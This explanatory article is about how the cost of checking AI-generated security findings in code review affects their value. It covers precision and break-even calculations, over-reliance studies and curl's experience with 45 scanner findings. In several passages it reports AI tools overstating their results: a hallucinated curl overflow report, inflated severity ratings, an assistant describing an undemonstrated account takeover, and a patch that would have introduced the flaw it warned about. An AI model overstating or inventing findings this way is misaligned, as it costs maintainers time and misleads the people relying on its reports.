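# Unvalidated AI findings in software security review: how the cost of checking decides whether they help

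## How AI findings reach a reviewer

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Security review looks for flaws that an attacker could use, in old code as well as new. People used to do both with the help of tools that search code for known bad patterns. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the first reading and produce findings. A finding is a claim by a model, a tool or a person that a particular piece of code has a flaw.

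A finding is unvalidated until somebody confirms or refutes it by examining or running the code. An uncertain finding is one that its source or reader thinks may well be wrong, but a model can report a finding with complete confidence before anyone has validated it. What people do with unvalidated findings depends heavily on the checking cost, which is the time, skill and computation needed to decide whether a finding is true and whether it matters.

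### Three routes

Most programmers meet AI findings as comments on a change they have proposed. GitHub, a large site for hosting code, calls such a proposal a pull request. A model reads the changed lines and some of the surrounding code, then comments on particular places. In March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's AI reviewer, Copilot, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site. It averaged about 5.1 comments per review and made no comments in 29% of its reviews.

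Findings also come from scans of a whole codebase, including parts unchanged for years. The product described in OpenAI's *Codex Security* first drafts a threat model, which describes where attackers can get in, which data are sensitive and which parts of the program trust which others. It then uses the threat model to guide its search of the code, and the owners can correct the threat model if it misdescribes how they run the software. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidate findings as of November 2, 2026, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

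The remaining route is a vulnerability report from an outsider, such as a researcher or someone hoping for a reward. It goes to a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides what changes go into it, and is often an unpaid volunteer. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists what the developers expect in a report: the affected versions, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it appears, and a reproducer, which is a script or input that demonstrates the claimed flaw when run. A significant fraction of the reports Linux developers receive now come from AI-assisted reading of the code.

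What a model finds depends partly on whether it reviews a pull request or a whole repository. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models at Airbnb, all since superseded, on flaws the company had already confirmed and fixed. The first test showed the model the pull request that had introduced the flaw, and the second showed it the whole repository just before the fix. GPT-5.5 found 52% of 40 flaws in the first test and 61% of 49 in the second. Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and 71%, and Opus 4.7 found 18% and 37%.

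The instructions probably explain much of the gap. For pull requests, Airbnb tells the model to report only issues the change introduces and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over adding noise, because complaints about code the author didn't write reduce trust in the tool. Opus 4.7 returned an empty list on 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. The samples are small, and only one of the differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

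### One finding and three responses

In an invented example, a library written in C reads address-book files, and one function copies each contact's name into a 64-byte block of memory. The file gives the name's length as a number from 0 to 255. If the function copies that many bytes without checking that they fit, a long name overwrites whatever the program keeps next to the block. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the extra bytes can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code.

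A model reads the function and finds no comparison between the length and 64. It outputs a structured entry, whose fields OpenAI lists as description, file and location, criticality, root cause and suggested remedy. Here the entry would contain the location (line 212 of `contact.c`), a high criticality rating, an explanation that a crafted file can corrupt memory, and a suggestion to reject names longer than 64 bytes. The entry becomes a comment beside line 212, a row in a list of scan results, or the body of an email to the maintainer.

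The reviewer now has a plausible paragraph and a line of code that does lack a length check, but these aren't enough to show that the bug is real. The check may be in another file. If the routine that opens address books already rejects names over 64 bytes, no longer name reaches line 212.

The reviewer can check the finding by reading the code that calls the function or by feeding the library a file with a 200-byte name. This takes time, but it usually settles whether the overflow is real. The reviewer can also paste in the proposed fix without checking. If the overflow was real, this removes it with almost no effort. If not, the code gains a redundant test, or a new fault if the fix is wrong. Dismissing the finding unchecked takes even less effort, but leaves the overflow in place if it is real.

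Records rarely distinguish these cases. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let users close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". A reviewer may choose "Incorrect" after an hour of testing or after a glance, or "Addressed" after pasting in a fix without reading it.

### True findings, false alarms and missed flaws

The model's report is a true finding if long names can reach line 212 and a false alarm if they cannot. A flaw that nobody reports is a missed flaw, and it is the hardest of the three to notice, because a review without comments looks the same whether the code is clean or the model missed something. In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi ran a preview of Copilot's reviewer over seven collections of vulnerable code with hundreds of documented flaws between them (*GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, 2025). It made fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or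 minor style, and none on the 878 files from a flawed version of the network analyser Wireshark. GitHub has since rebuilt the tool, so these results describe an older version.

Two ratios summarise the counts. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real flaws that get reported:

precision = true findings / (true findings + false alarms)

recall = true findings / (true findings + missed flaws)

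Studies of real code can rarely count both false alarms and missed flaws. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms of three common types from a rule-based tool at the Chinese company Tencent. Two rounds of human review had found 105 of them to be real, but nobody knows how many flaws the tool missed. Airbnb's researchers started from known flaws, so they could count misses. They did not score a finding as false when it matched no known flaw, because it might have been a real one that nobody had reported yet.

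| | True findings | False alarms | Missed flaws | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scan of code with 20 flaws | 12 | 28 | 8 | 30% | 60% |
| Tencent's alarms (Du and colleagues) | 105 | 328 | unknown | 24% | unknown |
| GPT-5.5 on Airbnb's pull requests (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri) | 21 | not scored | 19, one undecided | unknown | 52.5% |

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the word "validated"

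A true finding can still be unimportant, because not every bug is a vulnerability. A bug is any fault in a program. The usual definition of a vulnerability comes from the CVE programme, which assigns public identifiers to known vulnerabilities. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* gives it as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. Whether a bug is a vulnerability therefore depends largely on who can exploit it. The overflow at line 212 is a vulnerability if people import address books from strangers, but it is just a bug if the library reads only a file written by the machine's administrator, because the one person who can trigger it already controls the machine.

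Each project decides for itself which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Linux developers exclude crashes caused by mounting a maliciously crafted disk image, since mounting a disk already takes special privileges. They also exclude flaws that need a fake USB device. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel documentation, has a long list of such exclusions. The developers still want to hear about these bugs, but treat them as ordinary ones. Most reports sent to their security team turn out to be of this kind.

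Severity varies just as widely within one type of flaw. Anthropic's published list includes two overflows caused by copying data without a limit. The one in OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, is rated low. The other, in code that handles an incoming network message in the telephone server Asterisk, is rated critical.

"Validated" needs the same care, because people use it for very different amounts of evidence. Sometimes it means that a second model agreed with the finding. Such a check can help. At Tencent, the best combination of a language model with conventional analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the true ones. But the second model's agreement is still a prediction about code that nobody has run. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who used a second model to score the first, warn that the judge's accuracy limits what any score based on its judgments can mean.

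OpenAI uses "validation" to mean trying to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment before anyone sees the finding. A reproduced crash is good evidence of a bug, but it can mislead reviewers about how dangerous the bug is. For example, a test that calls the address-book function directly with a 200-byte name will crash it even if the rest of the library blocks names that long.

On Anthropic's dashboard, "confirmed valid" means that one of six outside security firms reproduced the issue and judged it real. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity findings, so the rate may not hold for candidates the firms haven't reviewed. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review, in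 some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

Acceptance by the maintainer is the strictest form of validation, since the maintainer knows how people use the program. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as "acknowledged by maintainer" if its report got a response, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the maintainer accepted the finding. By early November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of 5,087 reported findings and patched 629. Patches take a long time, so we can't infer much from the number patched about how many of the rest are false.

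### The experience with static analysis

Software teams dealt with unvalidated findings for decades before language models. Static analysis tools examine source code without running it, using rules such as "flag any copy whose length the program has not checked against the size of the destination". These tools cannot follow everything a large program might do, and their designers usually prefer false alarms to missed bugs. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-regarded open-source tools had false alarm rates above 95% for one common type of bug in projects the size of Linux. At Tencent, each alarm took a developer 10 to 20 minutes to inspect.

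*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get the company's engineers to use one such tool, FindBugs. In 2006 Google put the warnings on a dashboard, but few people visited it because it was outside their normal work. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640; many of the others were real but not important enough to fix. Finally, Google posted warnings as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

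Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. This includes warnings about real faults that developers left alone because they did not understand them, but excludes mistaken warnings that prompted someone to tidy the code. Checks that appear in code review must keep their rate of effective false positives below 10%. Sadowski and colleagues say this limit was somewhat arbitrary at first but turned out to suit developers.

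Other companies use a similar measure, the fix rate, which is how often a warning leads to a change in the code. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, explains that they use it because precision and recall can't be calculated without a complete list of the flaws in industrial code, which nobody has. The fix rate also depends on where the warning appears. TechBeacon reports that one team's fix rate rose to over 70% once the team showed the same analysis on each change, inside the code review interface.

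These measures worked better for tools whose mistakes people ignored than they do for persuasive findings. A reviewer who believes a false finding and adds a needless length check to the address-book library raises the fix rate as much as one who repairs a real overflow.

### What language models changed

A conventional tool prints a rule name and a line number, while a model writes an argument that includes the attacker's path, the consequence and a remedy. A correct argument saves the reviewer work, but an incorrect one can read just as well. On December 28, 2023, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received a report of a buffer overflow in its handling of WebSocket connections. The report was detailed and neatly laid out, but in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* Stenberg describes it as a hallucination, meaning something a model has made up. Linux developers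 complain in their documentation that AI-generated reports are too long and invent theoretical consequences.

AI tools can also find flaws that rules miss. Rules catch only what somebody thought to write a rule for, and they do badly on questions such as who should have permission to do what. In one of Airbnb's cases, GPT-5.5 found that any caller could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. Sonnet 4.6 described the same code as unconventional. But on three occasions GPT-5.5 opened a file containing a well-known unsafe way of loading data and reported nothing, although a simple rule for that call would have flagged it each time.

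The output also costs little. Du and colleagues found that a model could give a verdict on an alarm in under two minutes for at most 12 cents. Anyone with a subscription can point a model at code that someone else maintains, and many people do so at once. The Linux security team receives the same AI-discovered bug from several researchers, often on the same day. The cost of human review has not fallen nearly as fast. Anthropic calls independent human review the rate-limiting step in its programme, and by early November 2026 its outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidates.

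## When a finding is worth checking

A team that receives more findings than it can review has to decide which ones deserve the time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI approached this when it trained its code reviewer. They wanted findings that maximise this expression:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

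P(correct), or p, is the probability that the finding is true, and P(incorrect) is 1 − p. The cost saved, S, is what the team avoids by dealing with a real flaw before it causes trouble. The cost of human verification, or checking cost, V, is not multiplied by a probability because the reviewer spends that time whether the finding is true or false. The cost of a false alarm, F, covers any harm beyond the wasted check, such as interrupting a developer or causing one to stop reading the tool's comments.

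Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall mainly because they think people will stop reading a noisy tool's findings. They argue that users bypass such a tool even when it is technically sound, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They also note that a correct finding can have negative value. Their example is a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, where the fix saves almost nothing and someone still has to read the remark. They don't publish figures for the terms, and they call their balance of precision and recall an "opinionated guess".

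### Break-even precision

A finding is worth checking when the expression is above zero:

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Moving everything without a p to the right gives:

p(S + F) > V + F

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. It rises with the checking cost and falls as the saving grows.

Suppose that catching the suspected overflow in the address-book library now would save 5 hours of work if it is real, and that a false alarm would waste a quarter of an hour on top of the check. A reviewer who has the library running can feed it a long name and look at the result in half an hour. The break-even precision is then 0.75 / 5.25, or about 14%. A reviewer who first has to get an unfamiliar project to compile might need 4 hours, which raises the break-even precision for the same finding to 4.25 / 5.25, or about 81%.

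| Checking cost (hours) | Break-even if a true finding saves 5 hours | Break-even if it saves 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 8.5% |
| 8 | never worth checking | 16% |

The figures are invented, but they allow a rough comparison with real tools. At Tencent, 24% of the alarms were real and each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect, so checking them would save far more time than it took, even if each real alarm saved only 5 hours. Google's 10% limit on effective false positives is much stricter. It makes sense if a typical warning saves little, or if F is large because annoyed developers give up on the whole tool.

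### Rare flaws and false alarms

Precision depends on how common flaws are as well as on how good the tool is. Suppose a model scans 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. It reports 9 of the 10, for a recall of 90%, and wrongly reports 5% of the 990 sound functions, which is about 50. Of the roughly 59 findings the reviewer receives, 9 are true. Precision is therefore roughly 15%, even though the model classifies about 95% of the functions correctly.

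The share of findings that are true is just above the 14% needed to break even with half-hour checks. The checks take about 29 hours, the false alarms take up another 12, and the 9 true findings save 45, so the team gains about 3 hours. If each check takes 4 hours, the team needs 81% to break even and loses about 200 hours.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) measures overhead, the average number of findings a reviewer must examine to confirm one known vulnerability. At a precision of 15%, the overhead is between six and seven findings.

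*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this effect to systems that watch networks for break-ins, and it has been familiar in computer security since. The paper argued that the false alarm rate limits how well such systems perform, because real intrusions are so rare. The same holds for the 1,000 functions, where perfect recall would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 27%.

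One flawed function in a hundred is also a generous assumption. In the repositories that *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* (2024) examined, an average of 0.008% to 0.18% of functions were vulnerable. These figures include only known vulnerabilities, so the true share may be higher. At 0.18%, a model with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of about 3%.

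Newly written code can have far more bugs than that, which raises any reviewer's precision. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models that had to judge, explain and fix short programs accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones but rejected 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, 41% of their rejections would be right if 10% of the programs had bugs, and 73% if 30% did.

The break-even applies to each finding's own probability of being true, so a team can gain by checking only some findings even when average precision is near the break-even. Suppose the model can rank its 58 findings, and 6 of the 9 true ones are among the top 15. Checking just those 15, at half an hour each, leaves the team 20 hours ahead instead of 3. Only 7% of the remaining findings are true, so checking them loses time. A tool whose confidence scores help separate true findings from false ones is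 therefore worth more than its overall precision suggests.

### Checking, accepting or dismissing

OpenAI's expression gives the value of a finding that a reviewer checks. But the reviewer can also paste in the suggested fix or close the finding without checking it. A simplified example, again with invented figures, shows how the cost of checking affects which of these three options a reviewer chooses.

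Let dismissal be worth zero, and set F to zero to keep the algebra short. A reviewer who acts on an unchecked finding gains S if it is true and loses L if it is false, where L is the damage done by a needless or harmful change. A perfect check costs V and lets the reviewer act on true findings only. The three choices are then worth:

accept unchecked: pS − (1 − p)L

check first: pS − V

dismiss unchecked: 0

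Checking a finding is better than dismissing it when V is below pS, the average value a reviewer loses by ignoring the finding. Checking is better than accepting the finding when V is below (1 − p)L, the average damage from trusting it. Checking is therefore the best choice only when V is below both amounts. If V is above either amount, a rational reviewer accepts the finding without checking if p is higher than L / (S + L) and dismisses it if p is lower.

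With S at 5 hours and L at 3, that dividing line is 37.5%:

| Chance that the finding is true | Value of accepting (hours) | Value of a half-hour check | Value of a 4-hour check | Best choice if a check takes half an hour | Best choice if it takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.6 | −0.25 | −3.75 | dismiss | dismiss |
| 15% | −1.8 | 0.25 | −3.25 | check | dismiss |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.5 | −1 | check | accept |
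| 95% | 4.6 | 4.25 | 0.75 | accept | accept |

When a check takes half an hour, the reviewer checks findings that have a 15% or 60% chance of being true, but when it takes 4 hours, the reviewer checks nothing. Without checking, the reviewer acts on about 40 false findings out of every 100 with a 60% chance of being true, and throws away about 15 real flaws out of every 100 with a 15% chance. Slow checks therefore lead even a careful reviewer to rely too much on some findings and neglect others.

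Checking is most valuable for findings near the dividing line, where the reviewer is least sure what to do. Even there, a reviewer should spend at most SL / (S + L) on a check, which is just under 1.9 hours with these figures. If every check takes longer than that, no finding is worth checking.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a related result for a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the output. In their model, tiny differences in how well a worker spots AI errors can cause abrupt switches between these options, even though the workers have no biases and know how reliable the AI is. This suggests that a team's checking could collapse suddenly as its code gets harder to test, though the result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real teams.

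The illustration also makes over-reliance harder to judge. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) repeats a point from older research on automation: nobody can say whether people rely on a system too much without first defining how much checking would be optimal. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) gives the example of an AI whose answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. Accepting them all may well be a user's best option, but that user still scores 0.15 on a common kind of over-reliance measure, which here counts a partly right answer as half an error. Counting accepted false findings measures the damage, but it doesn't show that reviewers should have checked more.

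### Evidence that people respond to checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the cost-benefit account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each participant had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

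People accepted more wrong AI suggestions when the mazes grew from 10 by 10 squares to 25 by 25. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference on mazes of these sizes, but it reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50, presumably because following a line is much easier than solving a maze that size. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") left people about as over-reliant as no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions.

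A larger reward also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in a study where 114 participants worked on mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) likewise found that people asked an AI for advice less often when money was at stake.

These results support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or mistakes have worse consequences. It is less clear how far they apply to code. The mazes were low-stakes puzzles, and every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly went through a wall. A false report of an overflow has no such visible error when the length check is in another file.

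An explanation that is easy to read but hard to check may make people less likely to catch an AI's errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents. Both model-written explanations and passages retrieved from the documents made them more efficient. But the explanations made people rely on the AI more and catch fewer of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. The researchers suggest that people may have accepted the easy answer when it was hard to validate.

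Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work it out alone. If a correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one a penalty, the person should accept the AI whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time, avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth 2 cents to them, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 cents. The person should accept the advice of any AI that is right at least 60% of the time, even if they know it is less accurate than they are.

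In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Without a bonus for independent work, they accepted the AI's suggestion on 50.5% of images. This fell to 13.0% with a fixed bonus for every image they classified correctly by themselves, and to 19.9% when the bonus applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Many people who received the fixed bonus chose to "solve" an image and then submitted the AI's answer. They also ignored the AI more often on images where it was better than people. The targeted bonus did help on images where people were better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Incentives clearly change how much people rely on AI, but rewarding effort doesn't necessarily produce useful checks.

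The most relevant experiment on code is much smaller. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave 17 programmers several AI-written Python solutions to the same problem. Eight saw variable values update beside each line of code, while the other nine had to run the code and print the values themselves.

All six failures to validate the code came from the group without the live display. In three cases, programmers accepted a solution that handled ties wrongly. One of them had relied on a false comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In the other three, programmers ran out of time before they could tell which solutions worked, which the researchers count as under-reliance. The three-way choice predicts this combination of errors when checking takes a lot of time or effort, but the difference between the groups was not statistically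 significant (p = 0.206).

AI reviewers match their checking to the expected time savings more closely than people have been shown to. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The prompt set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours of lost time. Checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When told the true error rate, the model checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews. It usually checked nothing at an error rate of 2%, and always checked everything at 10% or above.

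When Lijo told the model that 3% of briefs were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it skipped most of the checks and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs. It missed none when given the true rate. Since the prompt supplied the costs, the experiment mainly shows that this model can follow them, and it is not direct evidence about people.

Human reviewers don't always choose deliberately how much to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews in which people who worked with AI agents said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But they didn't notice some of their lapses at the time. The cost-benefit account probably explains the general direction of people's behaviour better than it explains any single decision.

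### Where the calculation falls short

Real checks miss some false findings. If a check exposes only a fraction d of them and the reviewer acts on the rest, checking beats accepting the finding unchecked only while V is below d(1 − p)L. For a finding with a 60% chance of being true and an L of 3 hours, a perfect check is worth up to 1.2 hours, while a check that exposes 60% of false findings is worth up to 0.72 hours.

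Lijo treats checking as a search that the reviewer can stop at any time. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5), or 63% after 5 minutes and 95% after 15. If repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 10 hours later, checking saves time on average when the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time.

When the AI's error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile, a reviewer who searches for the ideal length of time misses errors in 0.85% of cases, however high that rate is. A better AI shortens the search but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors until it is good enough for the reviewer to stop checking. This exact result depends on the search formula and on knowing the AI's true error rate. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold can save 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes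 overall, once the time spent dealing with missed errors is counted. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes, so overestimating is safer.

The saving from a true finding is also hard to know before the check, because it depends partly on who can exploit the flaw. With 4-hour checks, the break-even is 81% if the saving is 5 hours and 8.5% if it is 50. Two careful reviewers who guess differently about the severity can therefore reach opposite decisions. The finding's own severity rating can't resolve their disagreement, because it is unvalidated too. Measured values would help, and *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* suggests a timed study that would compare the debugging time saved by a diagnosis with the time lost to extra false alarms.

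Estimating p also requires checking, so a team that stops checking can't find out whether it was right to stop. In Lijo's example, a team would have to audit 352 outputs in a row without finding an error before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. The simulated users in Biswas's model learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers, and using it without checking leaves them with too favorable a view of it.

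The person who decides whether to check a finding may not suffer all the damage if it is false. If a finding has a 60% chance of being true and a check takes an hour, the average damage from accepting it is 1.2 hours, so the team is better off checking. But a reviewer who expects somebody else to clean up half the damage counts only 0.6 hours, which is less than the hour a check takes, and accepts the finding unchecked. Huang and colleagues show that an employer can end up worse off after introducing AI for this reason, even though each worker chooses sensibly. They calculate that rewarding visible checking would lead more workers to check, but such a reward can easily go wrong. Holstein and colleagues offered a bonus, and some people copied the AI's answers to collect it.

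In open-source software, the people who check findings are even further removed from the people who benefit. The maintainer spends hours checking a finding, while most of the saving goes to users the maintainer will never meet. Someone who forwards a model's finding without checking it spends none of that time and may collect a reward if the finding is true.

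## What it takes to check a finding

A reviewer checks a finding by working through a series of questions about the claim, the code, the attacker and the project's rules, although the cost model treats the check as a single block of time. A firm "no" early on can save all the later work. The order varies, and many maintainers, for example, look for duplicates first.

### Deciding whether the fault is real

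Before testing a claim, the reviewer has to understand which input causes the problem, where it occurs, and what an attacker gains. One sentence would be enough to explain the address-book overflow, but AI-written reports are rarely that short. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) and other posts on the same blog, Stenberg complains that reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. Stenberg asks reporters to start with a few sentences they wrote themselves, partly to test whether they understand the flaw. The 19 practitioners in a workshop held by Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, 2026) also found model-written explanations too long. Understanding a claim also takes some security knowledge. Three of the six participants who answered a survey found the background and impact of vulnerabilities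 rather difficult to understand.

Finding the code can be hard even when a report gives a file and a line, because line numbers shift between versions and a program can crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. Some reports don't identify the right part of the software. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that reports without a clear affected component had about a third lower odds of turning out valid. A precise location can also be wrong. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people attack a test network with an AI assistant. One participant reported extracting passwords and other credentials from one machine, but the evidence showed that they came from another.

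The reviewer usually decides whether an attacker can reach the code by reading backwards from the flagged line to every place that calls it. The reviewer needs only one open route to confirm the finding, but must rule out every route to reject it, including any that skip the usual file-opening routine. That requires knowing the whole program, which may take an outsider days to learn.

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a false alarm that shows why reading the flagged lines isn't enough to check a finding. A model reported a critical SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The code built its query by pasting text into a template, a common cause of such flaws, but the text was a constant written into the program, so no attacker could change it. In a scan of another application, several of the highest-rated findings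 were in code that no user input could reach.

Reproducing the reported behaviour can show that a finding is real when reading the code leaves doubt. The reviewer builds the affected version, chooses the right settings and runs it on the reported input. This might take minutes for the address-book library, but for a network program the reviewer may also need a hostile server that sends the right replies in the right order.

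AI-written reports now often include a reproducer, which removes much of this work if it runs. Liu and colleagues identified only 34 reproducers as AI-generated. Maintainers rejected 8 of these (24%), compared with 5% of other reproducers. A failed run doesn't prove the finding false, because the fault may lie in the script or the reviewer's setup. When one of Yu and colleagues' participants could not reproduce a result, the AI corrected its script and the technical details, and the participant accepted the revised report. A successful run can also mislead. Maintainers rejected one of Liu and colleagues' own reports because the failure appeared only with special debugging checks switched on.

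Maintainers seem to read code more often than they run it when they check a report. In reports with no known AI involvement, Liu and colleagues counted an average of 0.70 code investigations per report in the first 30 days, compared with 0.30 attempts at reproduction or testing. They counted only actions visible in public replies, so the figures are weak evidence of how much time each activity took.

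### Deciding whether it matters

The reviewer now has to compare the behaviour with the documentation, because the software may be doing what its developers intended. If the address-book manual tells programmers to reject names over 64 bytes before calling the function, the maintainer may blame the calling program for the overflow. The comparison is hard for anyone who doesn't know the manual well, and manuals don't cover every case.

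Models often misjudge whether a finding is a security vulnerability. Earlier in 2026, a third party scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model and sent Stenberg a list of five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to SecurityWeek, three were issues that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. In Liu and colleagues' study, 25% of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described expected behaviour, and 23% were out of scope.

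Even behaviour that contradicts the manual may be only a bug rather than a vulnerability. Stenberg says AI models keep finding combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use, or failures so consistent that any programmer would notice them at once. To reject such a finding, a reviewer has to judge how people use the software, which can't be learned by running the code. Reports can also describe a consequence that nobody has demonstrated. One AI assistant in Yu and colleagues' experiment described a suspected password-reset flaw as account takeover, although it had neither reset a password nor logged in.

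Judging a flaw's severity takes the same knowledge in more detail. In September 2026, curl's developers learned of a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine during an upload. They rated it high but not critical after working out what an attack would need. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server, and the program has to reuse its memory in a specific pattern that differs between Linux distributions and library versions. Even then, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. The developers had to understand memory allocation and the encryption library, as well as curl, to work this out.

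A model's own severity rating may be little help. Contrast Security found that its simplest scanner gave very different ratings to identical patterns in the same program.

Duplicate reports are more of a worry than they used to be. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unknown vulnerabilities each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. Two reports of one mistake can have different titles, point to different lines of code and describe different consequences, so the reviewer may have to find the underlying cause of both before noticing that one fix covers them. Some earlier reports may also be private, so only people with access to them can check for duplicates.

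Repeated scans make findings harder to match. When Contrast Security ran the same scanner three times on the same code, only 17% of the distinct findings appeared in all three runs. Somebody therefore has to separate the new findings in each new list from the old ones.

### Forty-five findings at curl

The most detailed public example comes from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects for flaws. One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in late October 2026. On November 5, an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about the batch.

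Each claimed vulnerability came with its own report and a reproducer, and many included a suggested patch. Stenberg turned the reports into separate entries in curl's public issue tracker, spacing them over several days to avoid overloading the team. An entry stays in an "assess" state until the maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is.

The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and rated them all low severity, including the one Anthropic had rated medium. They judged 36 findings to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and its patch would have replaced curl's correct code with code containing the flaw the report warned about.

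Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something worth fixing. But Anthropic had sent them as vulnerabilities, and only 11% were. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the reports as high in quality but says they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

Some of that difference comes from curl's own rules. The project has been raising the threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and now treats more unlikely or far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because the CVE programme has an appeals process. If curl refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, somebody else can issue one.

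A few of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer still had to analyse the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote the post. He also noted that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, which makes many of the fixes less valuable.

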